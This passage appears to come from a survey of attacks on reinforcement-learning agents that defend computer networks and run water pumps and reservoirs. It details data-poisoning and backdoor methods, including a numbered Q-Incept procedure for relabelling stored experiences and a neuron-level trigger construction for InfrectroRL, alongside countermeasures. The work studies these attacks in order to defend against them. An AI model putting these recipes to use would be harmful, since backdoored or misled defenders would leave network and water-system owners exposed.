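4. Keep the one change of each kind that lowers the rating of a′ the most, and put both into the experience the agent learns from.

Against the A3C agent, the intruder looks for the changes that most reduce the probability of choosing a′. In both cases the intruder is trying to change which action the agent chooses. A larger error alone didn't do lasting damage, because an agent can badly misjudge how good its best action is and still choose it. But if the falsified state makes another action look better, the agent takes the wrong action and learns from the result.

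This attack was far more damaging. The average number of preserved machines fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent. In those runs, the intruder could read the agent's model and misreport any machine. Han and colleagues then took away some of these advantages:

- When the intruder could misreport only two particular machines as compromised and two as clean, the average number of preserved machines was still less than half what it was without an attack.
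- When the intruder had no access to the defender's model and trained a substitute, the attack was only slightly less effective, even if the substitute used the other algorithm. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites other work in which attacks also carried over from one RL algorithm to another.
- When the intruder could tamper with only the first three steps of each training episode, the attack was weaker but still worked.

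An intruder who knew the best sequence of actions in advance did more damage than one who didn't, especially to the DDQN agent. Trying to keep the agent from the right action worked better than trying to steer it towards a particular wrong one. It therefore seems to have been easier to disrupt the defence than to turn it against a chosen machine.

It isn't clear how much of the harm came from the defender's own isolations. A machine stops counting as preserved if the intruder takes it or the defender isolates it, and Han and colleagues don't separate the two. In some runs the intruder also captured the critical server, which suggests that the defender failed to isolate the right machines in time. The fall from 21 to 3.3 preserved machines therefore shows that falsified data can badly impair this defender, but not that the defender isolated about 18 healthy machines.

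As a countermeasure, Han and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training, which usually means training on examples of the attack. In their version, the defender raises a positive reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1, when it chose the action deliberately rather than at random. Early in an attack, the agent's preferred action is probably still right, so a small bonus encourages the agent to keep choosing it. They tested this on the DDQN agent against an intruder who could read its model but misreport only a few machines. Training became much less vulnerable, and without an attack the only side effect was some delay. They called the results preliminary.

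### An attacker who sees part of the network

The same group removed one of the least realistic assumptions a year later. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, the network has 100 machines and 172 links, and the attacker knows only part of it: 34 machines in one version and 51 in the other. The defender still sees everything. If the critical server is safe and the action is possible, the reward at step t is

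rₜ = 1 − α(Uₜ/100)βᵗ − r_c Cₜ βᵗ − r_m M

Uₜ is the number of machines that cannot reach the critical server, Cₜ is the number the attacker has just compromised, and M is 1 if the defender migrates the server and 0 otherwise. The constants r_c and r_m set the penalties for a compromise and a migration. α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 increases the penalty for delay. The reward is −1 if the attacker takes the critical server or the defender attempts an impossible action.

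With α and β set to 1, isolating one more healthy machine lowers the reward by only 0.01 per step. As in CAGE 2, someone had to choose how heavily to penalize unnecessary interruptions.

Without tampering, the best policies isolated four machines and preserved 92 in the first version, and isolated five and preserved 82 in the second. The intruder trained a substitute agent on the visible part of the network and used it to choose which machines to misreport. It could tamper only with machines on a short list, which held at most eight to report as compromised and two to report as clean, and it could change no more than two of each kind per step.

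The attack worked against both algorithms, and generally worked better when the intruder could see more of the network. With the most powerful version of the attack, the intruder captured the critical server in almost every run. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the defender's model secret is not an effective protection. They also found that random errors in the reported states were not an effective attack, although other researchers had found that random noise harmed RL agents in other settings. A defender that copes well with faulty sensors may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

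The earlier countermeasure did not work well on this network, so the group designed another, called inversion. The defender assumes someone has tampered with each state it receives. It reverses the intruder's search, looking across all 100 machines for the changes that would make its currently preferred action look best, and then trains on the corrected state. Against the strongest attack, inversion reduced how often the intruder compromised the critical server to less than 30% of runs on average. It helped even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false reports. Without an attack, the agent usually still learned the best policy, and the DDQN agent preserved at most one machine fewer.

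A loss rate of nearly 30% is still high for a critical server, and the search slows training considerably. The method also relies on the agent's preferred action being roughly right, so if the agent has already learned a bad habit, the correction might reinforce it. Han and colleagues did not test the defence against an intruder who knew about it and planned around it.

### Whether an intruder could falsify the data

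Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the American research organisation MITRE and the National Security Agency, doubt that an intruder could carry out either of these attacks. A network defender gets its observations from logs, databases and traffic records, which its owner can protect with ordinary tools such as cryptography. They argue that an intruder who could still rewrite this data would be unlikely to start by trying to fool the defender. They cite both of Han and colleagues' papers as examples of work that makes unrealistic assumptions.

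The objection is strong against the first attack. To flip well-chosen rewards, an intruder must read and alter experiences inside the training process, and someone with that much access may be able to send isolation commands directly. Still, an attacker can sometimes change a reward without access to the training process. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes a defender that receives +1 if two machines have had no failed remote logins in the last five seconds, and −1 if they appear to be under attack. Anyone who can reach those login pages could presumably lower the reward by typing wrong passwords.

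The objection is weaker against the second attack. Cryptography can stop others from altering a report on its way to the defender, but it can't make a compromised machine send a true report. In this attack, the intruder has already compromised every machine it misreports as clean. An intruder with full control of a machine could plausibly silence the sensor running on it. Making a healthy machine look compromised is harder, because the intruder doesn't control it and would have to forge an alert or cause a real one. *RESTRAIN* (2025) models a network of smart devices in which an attacker sends the central hub reports of events that never happened, and the hub then triggers unauthorised actions in the devices. The attacker sends as few false reports as possible to avoid alerting a defending agent.

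Molina-Markham and colleagues propose an attack that requires no forgery. The intruder uses machines they already control to do things that ordinary users do, such as copying files to another machine or logging in remotely. The logs record these actions accurately, but the defender learns the wrong lesson from them. To do this well, the intruder has to work out which observation would mislead the defender most and which actions on the network would most probably produce it. To find those actions, the researchers suggest writing the possible behaviours as a probabilistic program and calculating which runs of the program best explain the desired observation. They leave a full study of this to later work.

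They ran a small experiment in FARLAND, their framework for training network defenders. An intruder tried to steal a valuable file from a network of ten machines. The defender could isolate a machine or move it to a honey network, a fake network that keeps the intruder busy. Its reward favoured trapping the intruder there over isolating them, and penalised acting against benign machines. The defender observed counts of events such as file transfers, logins, scans and failed requests.

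Without deception, the outcome depended heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. The best agent let the intruder steal a fake file from a honey network, and its average reward approached 1. Other agents let the intruder take the real file most of the time. When the researchers kept the best agent's settings but had the intruder add user-like actions during training, the intruder usually stole the real file, and the defender never learned a suitable policy. A companion paper, *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021), cautions against using RL for network defence without robust protection from attacks of this kind.

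The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single configuration on a very small network. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with the same amount of extra activity from innocent users, so the defender may have failed either because the intruder's behaviour was deceptive or because more noise made the task harder to learn. The experiment doesn't show how often the defender isolated or moved the wrong machine.

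The deceptive-intruder threat model better supports the claim that the authority to isolate machines is an attack surface. This intruder needs only a foothold inside the network, which is the situation the defender exists to deal with, and stronger protection of the logs would not help. Han and colleagues provide better measurements, but their intruder has unusual access, so their figures are more useful as an indication of how bad the damage could get. Neither group counted isolations of healthy machines, so the experiments give more direct support to the claim that an intruder can make such a defender fail than to the claim that an intruder can turn it against its owner's machines.

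### Recent tests against trained defenders

An attacker can mislead a defender without tampering with its training, and sometimes without trying to. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a CAGE 2 defender from Cardiff that has one expert policy for B-line, the direct attacker, and another for the more methodical Meander. When the researchers slowed Meander down, the Cardiff defender chose the policy for B-line and did very badly, even though its observations were as accurate as before. A second defender, which applies one more general policy to a graph of the network, scored about as well against the slowed Meander as against the original, or slightly better.

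*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, trained attackers specifically to beat five finished defenders, which did not learn during the test. Four of the defenders played CAGE 4, a later contest in the CAGE series in which several agents defend a military network together. The fifth ran in another simulator, CyberWheel. A small language model reads a summary of an earlier attack and writes a plan, which a second model turns into a program. The program runs against the defender, and the resulting score is used to train the first model to write better plans.

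The table shows each defender's average score, where lower is worse for the defender. The scripted attacker is the simulator's standard opponent. The ordinary RL attacker learned step by step with PPO, the algorithm many of the defenders also use.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary RL attacker | Trident attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| Hierarchical, first version (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
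| Hierarchical, second version (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separate agents (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average loss of 628%. That figure depends partly on how small the original losses were, but every defender did much worse against the Trident attacker than against the script. An attacker that learns isn't always stronger, though. The ordinary RL attacker did less harm than the script to the second hierarchical defender, while in CyberWheel it did slightly more harm than Trident.

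These tests don't show that the attackers provoked harmful isolations. Masukawa and colleagues give examples of better tactics, such as giving up on a machine after several failures because it may be a decoy, or concentrating on machines where the attacker already has some control. They report total scores, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the intruder and how much from the defender's own responses. The attacker also trained separately for each defender, with many trial attacks, which a real intruder would struggle to do. Someone with a copy of the defender could train in private, but anyone practising on the live network would risk being noticed.

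RL-based attackers like these have been studied much less than defenders, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), which tests a learned attacker against a hierarchical CAGE 4 defender.

One remedy is to train the defender against attackers that adapt to it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the CAGE 2 attacker new actions, lets it learn to use them against trained defenders and then retrains the defenders against it. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) repeats such a process many times. In each round, a program computes the best mixture of each side's existing policies, and RL trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture. The new policies are then added to the existing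 ones. If each new policy were the best possible response, the process would converge on an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy. RL finds only approximately best responses, so that guarantee no longer strictly holds. A defender trained this way should be harder to surprise, but only with tactics that the simulated attacker can use.

### Limiting how much the defender can cut off

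An owner can also limit the damage by capping how many machines the defender can isolate, even if the defender remains just as easy to fool. In Han and colleagues' tests, the best policies trained on untampered data isolated only four or five machines. A cap of five, enforced by the network controller, would have left those policies unchanged and stopped a misled defender from isolating dozens.

The number of isolation commands is a rough measure of disruption, however, because isolating one well-connected machine can also cut off everything behind it. A better limit would cap the number of machines that lose contact with the critical server, which the 2019 reward already includes as Uₜ. The controller could calculate the effect of each proposed isolation and refuse any that would exceed the limit. Molina-Markham and colleagues planned a related check that would let a defender change the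 network only if the change followed fixed rules, such as keeping certain regions separate.

A fixed limit on isolations lets the intruder use up the allowance with false alarms before the real attack. The owner would therefore need a way to approve further isolations quickly, or to reconnect machines that turn out to be healthy. A limit also would not have saved the critical server in the runs where the defender failed to isolate the intruder in time.

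## A defender with a hidden trigger that makes it stop acting

In Han and colleagues' experiments, falsified data made the defender perform worse overall, so an owner who tested it before use might have noticed. A backdoor is harder to notice because the defender behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its observations. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes an attack called Q-Incept, which was used to plant a backdoor in a CAGE 2 defender. The trigger was meant to make the defender do nothing, and it usually did.

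Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and let a⁺ be the target action, which the attacker wants the policy to take. The attack succeeds to the extent that the probability π(a⁺ | δ(s)), averaged over states, is close to 1. It stays hidden to the extent that, when the trigger is absent, the policy earns as much reward as one trained on clean data.

### Why altered rewards are not enough

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to reward the target action. TrojDRL, an attack from 2019, adds the trigger to some of the agent's observations during training, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that fixed rewards like these can't work for every task. In some tasks, the later consequences of the target action are bad enough to outweigh the +1 reward. In others, the agent takes a slower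 route to its goal to collect the reward more often, which worsens its normal performance.

Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates a different reward for each altered step:

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. An agent values an action at r + γV(s′), so the subtraction cancels the γV(s′) term, leaving the target action worth 1 and every other action worth 0.

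But this can require rewards far outside the normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the TrojDRL and SleeperNets attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these rewards, and many RL programs already clip or rescale rewards, which removes most of the attack's effect.

The Q-Incept paper shows the problem with a small example. An agent in the Start state has two actions. Action a leads to Prosper, where the agent earns a reward of 1 on every later step. The target action a⁺ leads to Terminate, which ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, action a is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

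Suppose the attacker can add the trigger to Start and change the reward there, but must keep it between 0 and 1. At most, they can give a reward of 1 for a⁺ and 0 for a. The agent still prefers a, which is worth 9 to it, compared with 1 for a⁺. It prefers a for any γ above one half. Some versions of TrojDRL also force the agent to take a⁺ more often during training, but that only gives it more experience of the episode ending early.

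Q-Incept changes the record of what the agent did. If the agent took action a and reached Prosper, the attacker edits the stored experience to show that the trigger was present and the agent took a⁺. The agent then learns that a⁺ leads to Prosper whenever the trigger is present.

| Tampering (γ = 0.9) | Value of a in the triggered Start | Value of a⁺ in the triggered Start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
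| Rewards changed, within 0 to 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Rewards changed and actions relabelled | 9 | 10 |

The target action's value is now higher by 1, whatever γ is. When the trigger appears after deployment, the agent takes a⁺ and the episode ends with no reward.

In a network, the relabelled experience might begin with an intruder on a server. The defender restores the server, which removes the intruder. The altered record keeps this outcome but shows the trigger on and the action as "do nothing", so the defender learns that intruders go away by themselves when the trigger is on.

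The full attack repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Let the agent finish an episode without interference, then read the stored states, actions and rewards.
2. Use a separate Q-network, trained on the agent's untampered experiences, to estimate how much better or worse than average each action was. Pick a small share β of the steps, favouring those where the action was unusually good or bad.
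3. Add the trigger to the chosen states. Where the action was better than average, replace it with a⁺.
4. Set the reward to the highest seen so far if the recorded action is now a⁺, and to the lowest otherwise.
5. Adjust the reward of the step before to offset the change, so that the agent's estimates for normal states stay roughly correct.

Because the attacker edits the records after the episode ends, someone watching the simulator would see only ordinary play. Rathbun and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the attack, a⁺ is the best action in every triggered state and the best policy for normal states is unchanged. The practical version relies on estimated values, so the proof gives reason to expect the attack to work but doesn't guarantee it.

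### The test on CAGE 2

The defender learned with PPO over 5 million steps. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* describes its normal observation as a list of 52 bits, four for each of the 13 machines. Rathbun and colleagues added a trigger bit, set to 1 in the altered states and 0 otherwise. All three attacks had to keep their rewards within the range the attacker had already seen. Each result is an average over five training runs and 100 episodes.

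| Share of steps altered | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Normal score after Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | −44.19 |
| 1% | 93.21% | 0.06% | 5.64% | −45.49 |
| 1.5% | 100% | 0.54% | 2.24% | −50.98 |
| 2% | 98.62% | 1.86% | 5.11% | −49.41 |

The best possible score is zero. Defenders trained on clean data averaged −45.17, with a standard deviation of 15.65. At 1%, the backdoored defenders scored only 0.32 points worse, far less than the usual difference between two clean training runs. Even the drop of nearly 6 points at 1.5% would be hard to distinguish from bad luck in training. An owner who accepted defenders based on their scores would have accepted the backdoored ones.

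The success rate at 1% has a standard deviation of 15.13, which is large for such a high average. Four runs at almost 100% and one at about 66% would produce these figures, although the paper doesn't list the individual runs. The attack was much less reliable at 0.5%. An appendix gives slightly different results for that level, with 30.06% success and a normal score of −48.64.

Relabelling the actions accounted for most of the difference. Without that step, success at 1% stayed below 5%. The poor results for SleeperNets and TrojDRL are specific to bounded rewards, so an owner who neither clips nor checks rewards may still be vulnerable to those attacks.

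CAGE 2 was one of the harder targets. On four Atari games and a simulated robot car, Q-Incept reached 100% attack success while altering 0.3% of steps or fewer. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that CAGE 2 was harder to attack because it has many actions and doing nothing is never a good one. Even 1% of 5 million steps is 50,000 falsified experiences, so the attacker needs lasting access to the training process.

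The success rate is the share of triggered states in which the defender chose to do nothing, and the study didn't measure how far an intruder got while the defender was idle. The trigger was also an artificial extra bit that no sensor reports, and the researchers chose it so that a triggered state could never be confused with a normal one. A real intruder would need a trigger they could cause from inside the network, such as a rare combination of alerts, and would have to keep causing it for as long as they wanted the defender idle.

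The study also did not test a disruptive action such as Restore. The theory applies to any target action, and in other tasks the backdoor triggered an active one, such as accelerating the robot car. A backdoor that makes a defender restore the operational server therefore seems feasible, but the CAGE 2 result is evidence only that a backdoor can make a defender stop acting.

### Permission and reliance

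The two backdoors call for different protection. If a backdoor made the defender restore the operational server, the owner could prevent this by withholding permission for that action. Withholding permissions would not help against a backdoor that makes the defender stop acting, because it cannot make an idle defender act.

The harm from inaction depends on how much the owner relies on the defender to stop attacks that nobody else would stop. Suppose two companies run the same backdoored defender and give it the same authority. One still has analysts on duty at night who can isolate a machine themselves, while the other gave up its night shift when it bought the defender. An intruder who sets off the trigger at 3 a.m. meets some resistance at the first company and none at the second.

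Cadet and colleagues tested a defender called Monitor, which watches without acting. The backdoored defender would presumably do about as badly as Monitor if the trigger stayed on throughout an attack.

Requiring human approval doesn't solve this either, since an idle defender submits nothing for approval. Someone watching the defender could step in, but they would have to notice a missing action, and inaction is often correct, as it was against Sleep, the CAGE 2 opponent that never attacks. To tell whether the trigger caused a pause, the observer needs evidence of the intrusion from a source other than the defender.

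An owner could also forbid inaction in certain situations, as Cadet and colleagues did with Blue-R once it had found a compromised machine. If a separate program with its own detector enforced such a rule, the trigger could no longer keep the defender idle. Banning only the "do nothing" action would be too weak, because an attacker could make the trigger cause a useless action instead, such as analysing the same healthy workstation repeatedly. But a rule that forces the defender to respond also makes false alarms more disruptive, and an intruder who can forge alerts could use it to take machines offline.

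A simpler backup is a second way to respond that doesn't depend on the learned policy, such as a fixed rule that isolates a machine after several independent alerts, or an analyst with the authority and tools to act. Both cost money, and the organization may have bought the defender partly to save on analysts.

### How an attacker could get in

Q-Incept requires an attacker who can read and rewrite the agent's stored experiences during training. The SleeperNets paper, which introduced this kind of access, assumes that the attacker has broken into the training machine. As Molina-Markham and colleagues argue about data poisoning, someone with that much access may have easier ways to do harm. But a backdoor remains in the policy after the attacker loses access, and the owner carries it into the network that the policy will defend, which the attacker may never have been able to reach directly.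 An employee at a supplier could have the access needed to plant one.

Later attacks need less access to the training process. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*. Both exploit the way people build RL agents from shared code and ready-made models.

The first, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, the standard code that stores the agent's recent experiences. The malicious version alters rewards and observations when it detects the trigger. A developer who downloads this buffer and trains an agent with it plants the backdoor in that agent. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer doesn't help, because the new agent also learns from falsified experiences.

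The second, InfrectroRL, changes a finished policy. The attacker needs no training data and only minutes of computing time. They could take a published model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. The attack turns one neuron in each layer of the neural network into part of a switch. The first of these neurons calculates

q(s) = max(0, Σ wₙsₙ + b)

where sₙ are the numbers in the observation, wₙ their weights and b a constant. The attacker sets the weight to zero for every input outside the trigger, and chooses b so that the sum is positive only when the trigger is complete or very nearly so.

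For example, a trigger might be three bits that must read 1, 1, 0. With weights of 1, 1 and −1 and b = −1.5, the weighted sum plus b is 0.5 when the trigger is complete. If any bit is wrong, the total is −0.5 or less and the neuron stays at zero. Later layers amplify the neuron's output until it overrides every action except the target.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. With InfrectroRL, the agents chose the target action in at least 99% of triggered steps in every game, and without the trigger they kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance. TrojanentRL was less consistent, with success rates from 23% to 100%. They tested neither attack on a network defender. The three-bit example suggests that InfrectroRL would suit observations made of bits. But a CAGE 2 observation is much smaller than a game screen, so cutting a neuron off from most of its inputs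 might do more noticeable damage there.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor through the simulator used for training. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a simulator that does this without changing or seeing the rewards. When the trigger is present and the agent doesn't choose the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses. When the agent does choose the target action, the simulator carries out a sensible action in its place. Random actions nearly always lead to worse results, so the agent learns to choose the target action when the trigger is present. The attack, called Daze, worked in Atari games and simulated robots, and the backdoor also worked on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision. The paper doesn't mention network defence, but network defenders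 also train in shared simulators such as CybORG.

### Finding or suppressing a backdoor

The range check on rewards is the defence that takes the least effort. It catches SleeperNets and TrojDRL when they use large rewards, but it misses Q-Incept, which keeps rewards within the range, and InfrectroRL, which doesn't involve rewards.

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed cleaning the observations instead. Their method collects normal observations, finds the main ways they vary, and removes anything in a new observation that doesn't fit those patterns. In Q\*bert, it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% when the trigger was a checkerboard in the corner of the screen. But the cleaning left a visible trace of the checkerboard. Rathbun and colleagues then trained the agent to respond to that trace, and no setting of the method could stop the attack without ruining the agent's play.

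Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated the same method with a trigger that looks normal. In the game Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, the trigger was a missing tile where the game's rules would not allow a gap. The method failed to remove the trigger. It also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training. The network equivalent might be a set of alerts that are each routine but never occur together, which a defender's owner would have little reason to filter out.

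The researchers therefore looked inside the policy for signs of the trigger. In a small grid world, a backdoored agent walked into lava when the lava squares formed a cross. The researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons during 10,000 episodes without a trigger and trained simple classifiers to recognise unusual activity. At best, the classifiers detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the others.

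Those are good figures for a laboratory test, but triggers would be rare in practice. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. The proposed response to an alarm is to switch to a fallback, such as a human operator. The warning would be of little use to an owner without a fallback, and an owner who has one already depends less on the defender.

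Two other defences, BIRD and SHINE, try to remove the backdoor from the policy. Both worked against TrojDRL in Vyas, Caron and colleagues' tests. The cleaned agents scored 20 or more in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Against InfrectroRL, the average score stayed at about −20 after either defence. For TrojanentRL, the researchers argue that any defence based on retraining must fail if it uses the same malicious buffer, but they didn't test this. Retraining with a clean buffer might well remove the backdoor.

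Several methods proposed in 2026 monitor the defender while it runs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, report that backdoored policies assign unusual probabilities to their actions even when no trigger is present, and they use this to detect and suppress suspicious actions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) builds a statistical model of the agent's normal behaviour and flags steps where the model is unusually uncertain, without access to the policy's weights. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to search for backdoors in a finished policy, without access to its weights or to clean data. According to the paper, a backdoor is especially hard to detect when the trigger is another agent's behaviour over several steps, because no single observation reveals it. An intruder's sequence of scans and logins could be such a trigger.

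A defender that stops acting may be hard to detect with methods that look for abnormal behaviour, because doing nothing is normal on a quiet network. Suppressing the planted action also doesn't determine which of the 144 other actions in CAGE 2 the defender should take instead.

Prevention is easier for an owner who controls the training. Rathbun and colleagues advise isolating the training system to make it hard for outsiders to reach, and Vyas, Caron and colleagues recommend verifying where code and models come from. Someone who buys a finished defender can check that the file matches the one the supplier released. This would expose changes made after release, but not a backdoor already present when training ended.

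## Agents that operate valves and gates in water systems

An agent that runs pumps and valves makes mistakes that are harder to reverse than a network defender's. Someone can usually bring back a machine that a defender wrongly restored or isolated, but spilled water can't be returned to a tank. In *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks*, Murillo, Salaorni and colleagues (2022) nevertheless propose such an agent as a defence. They argue that intrusion detectors for water systems don't determine how to run the system once an attack has begun. Their agent would adjust pumps and valves at that point to limit the damage.

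### Running the pumps during an attack

The agent works in DHALSIM, the Digital Hydraulic Simulator, which models the flow of water and the computers that control it. Salaorni describes the tests in detail in *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, the thesis behind the project. The simulated town has one reservoir, two tanks and two pumps, and the agent controls only the pumps. Small industrial computers read the tank levels and send them to a central server, where the agent runs.

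Every ten simulated minutes, the agent observes the time, the day, the level of each tank, the pressure just beyond the pumps and the recent average demand. One version also receives a bit that shows whether an attack is under way. The agent then chooses one of four settings: both pumps off, only the first on, only the second on, or both on. It uses deep Q-learning, the basis of Han and colleagues' DDQN agent. The reward at each step is

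r = (water delivered ÷ water requested) − (number of pumps switched ÷ 2) − overflow penalty

The first term lies between 0 and 1. The overflow penalty begins when a tank passes a chosen threshold, such as 95% of its maximum level, and rises to 1 when the tank is full. The switching penalty exists because large pumps take time to start and stop, and needless switching wastes energy.

In the test weeks, an attacker between the sensors and the server falsifies tank levels for 18 hours at a time. On Tuesday the first tank appears to hold 0.1 metres of water. On Thursday the second appears to hold 10 metres, close to its maximum of 10.7. On Saturday both appear to hold 0.1 metres, which gives the agent a reason to keep pumping into tanks that may be nearly full.

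Salaorni compared two agents. The "uninformed" one trained without attacks and had no attack bit. The "informed" one trained on weeks with and without attacks, and its attack bit was always correct. Each table cell shows the share of requested water delivered, followed by the thesis's rating of the overflow risk.

| Demand | Uninformed, no attack | Uninformed, attack | Informed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
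| Very low | 0.864, high | 0.864, high | 0.953, low |
| Low | 0.864, high | 0.863, high | 0.947, low |
| Middle | 0.859, moderate | 0.860, moderate | 0.931, low |
| High | 0.854, low | 0.854, low | 0.902, very low |

The attacks seem to make no difference to the uninformed agent, but Salaorni warns that the falsified data also distort the delivery figures. The agent was a poor controller even without an attack. It had learned to leave the pumps running when demand was low, which Salaorni attributes to too little training (50 simulated weeks).

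Saturday's attack completely fooled the agent at low demand. The agent's reward rose quickly because the simulator calculates the overflow penalty from the reported tank level, and a reported level of 0.1 metres incurs no penalty. An agent that kept training on such rewards would learn to treat pumping into a full tank as safe.

The informed agent did better, but the test can't show why, because the two agents differed in both their training and their attack bit, and the informed agent had no test weeks without attacks. Salaorni notes that it didn't seem to respond to the attacks and tended to run one pump at a time. It may simply have learned a more cautious pumping schedule. Murillo and colleagues report that their agent met demand without overflowing the tanks, which is more favourable than the results in the thesis support.

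A person could have approved every pump change, since the uninformed agent switched pumps only 25 to 33 times a week, but this would not have prevented the failure. Leaving the pumps on needed no approval, and an operator looking at the same server would have seen the same false levels. A float switch in each tank, wired directly to the pumps, could have stopped them whatever the server reported.

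### Teaching a reservoir controller to cause an overflow

In DHALSIM, the attacker falsified the agent's observations, and the reward changed as a side effect. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study an attacker who falsifies only the reward, and they calculate how large the falsification must be. Their example is a controller that decides when to release water from a hydroelectric reservoir and has no security task.

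The reservoir has three levels: full, medium and lowest. At each step the agent opens or shuts a valve that leads to the turbine. It receives a cost instead of a reward and tries to keep the total low. A negative cost is income from electricity. The discount factor β is 0.8. The last column, Q, is the long-run cost if the agent takes the listed action now and the best actions afterwards.

| Level | Valve | Cost now | Chance of full / medium / lowest next | Long-run cost |
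|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Shut | 30 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 8.71 |
| Full | Open | −5 | 30% / 70% / 0% | −26.61 |
| Medium | Shut | 6 | 60% / 40% / 0% | −15.48 |
| Medium | Open | −10 | 10% / 20% / 70% | −27.19 |
| Lowest | Shut | 0 | 10% / 50% / 40% | −19.12 |
| Lowest | Open | 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% | −15.30 |

The best policy is to open the valve at the full and medium levels and shut it at the lowest, so that the reservoir can refill. The attacker wants the agent to learn the same policy, except that it shuts the valve when the reservoir is full, which causes an overflow.

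To do this, the attacker reports false costs, always giving the same false cost for the same level and valve setting. Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning still converges under such an attack, but it converges on values that fit the false costs. They also prove a limit on how far those values can move. If the attacker changes no cost by more than ε, the change to any long-run cost is at most

ε + 0.8ε + 0.64ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5ε

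At the full level, shutting the valve has a long-run cost of 8.71 and opening it has a long-run cost of −26.61. The attacker must close this gap of 35.32 before the agent will prefer to shut the valve. Splitting the change equally, by lowering the cost of shutting and raising the cost of opening by 17.66 each, keeps the larger of the two changes as small as possible. Since neither cost can move by more than 5ε, ε must be at least 17.66 ÷ 5, or about 3.53.

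Huang and Zhu call the set of costs within this distance of the true ones the robust region. The agent can't learn the attacker's policy from costs inside this region. An attacker who can change each cost by at most 3.5 therefore can't succeed, whether they change the cost of one combination of level and valve setting or all six, because the bound depends on the largest single change.

But exceeding 3.53 doesn't guarantee an attacker success, because the bound is conservative. If the valve stays shut permanently at the full level, the reservoir stays full and the long-run cost is five times the reported cost. For the long-run cost to fall below −26.61, the reported cost must fall below −5.32. An attacker who changes only this cost must therefore lower it by more than 35, for example from 30 to about −6. An attacker who can change all six costs must move them by more than 17.66, lowering this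 one and raising the rest.

The guarantee also covers only one target policy. Suppose the attacker wants to drain the reservoir by making the agent open the valve at the lowest level too. The gap there is only 3.82, so the radius of the robust region is about 0.38. An attacker who can falsify all six costs could close this gap by subtracting 2 from the cost of opening the valve at the lowest level and adding 2 to the other five, so a cap of 3.5 on each change prevents the overflow but not the draining. An attacker who can falsify only one cost would need to change it by about 3.8, just above the cap.

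An attacker can also make the agent choose wrongly at one water level by falsifying the cost at another. If the agent receives a cost of 1.5 instead of −10 for opening the valve at the medium level, it will also open the valve at the lowest level, because it no longer calculates any benefit from letting the reservoir refill. Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who can falsify only the costs at the full level, but by any amount, can make the agent shut the valve when the reservoir is full and open it at both other levels, whatever the true costs are.

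The margin also depends on the costs and discount factor the designer chooses. Some of the paper's later calculations use a cost of 9 instead of 30 for shutting the valve at the full level, which would make the radius for the overflow policy about 1.4. A discount factor closer to 1 makes small falsifications more powerful, since at 0.99 a false cost can accumulate to 100 times its size.

Defenders that keep learning after installation share this weakness. The attack is more systematic than the reversed rewards that Han and colleagues tested on a network defender, because it falsifies every report for a chosen action. The exact guarantee applies less well to these defenders. It covers Q-learning that stores a separate value for each state and action, but most of the defenders described so far use neural networks that only approximate those values. A defender's owner would also need to know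 the attacker's target to calculate the relevant radius.

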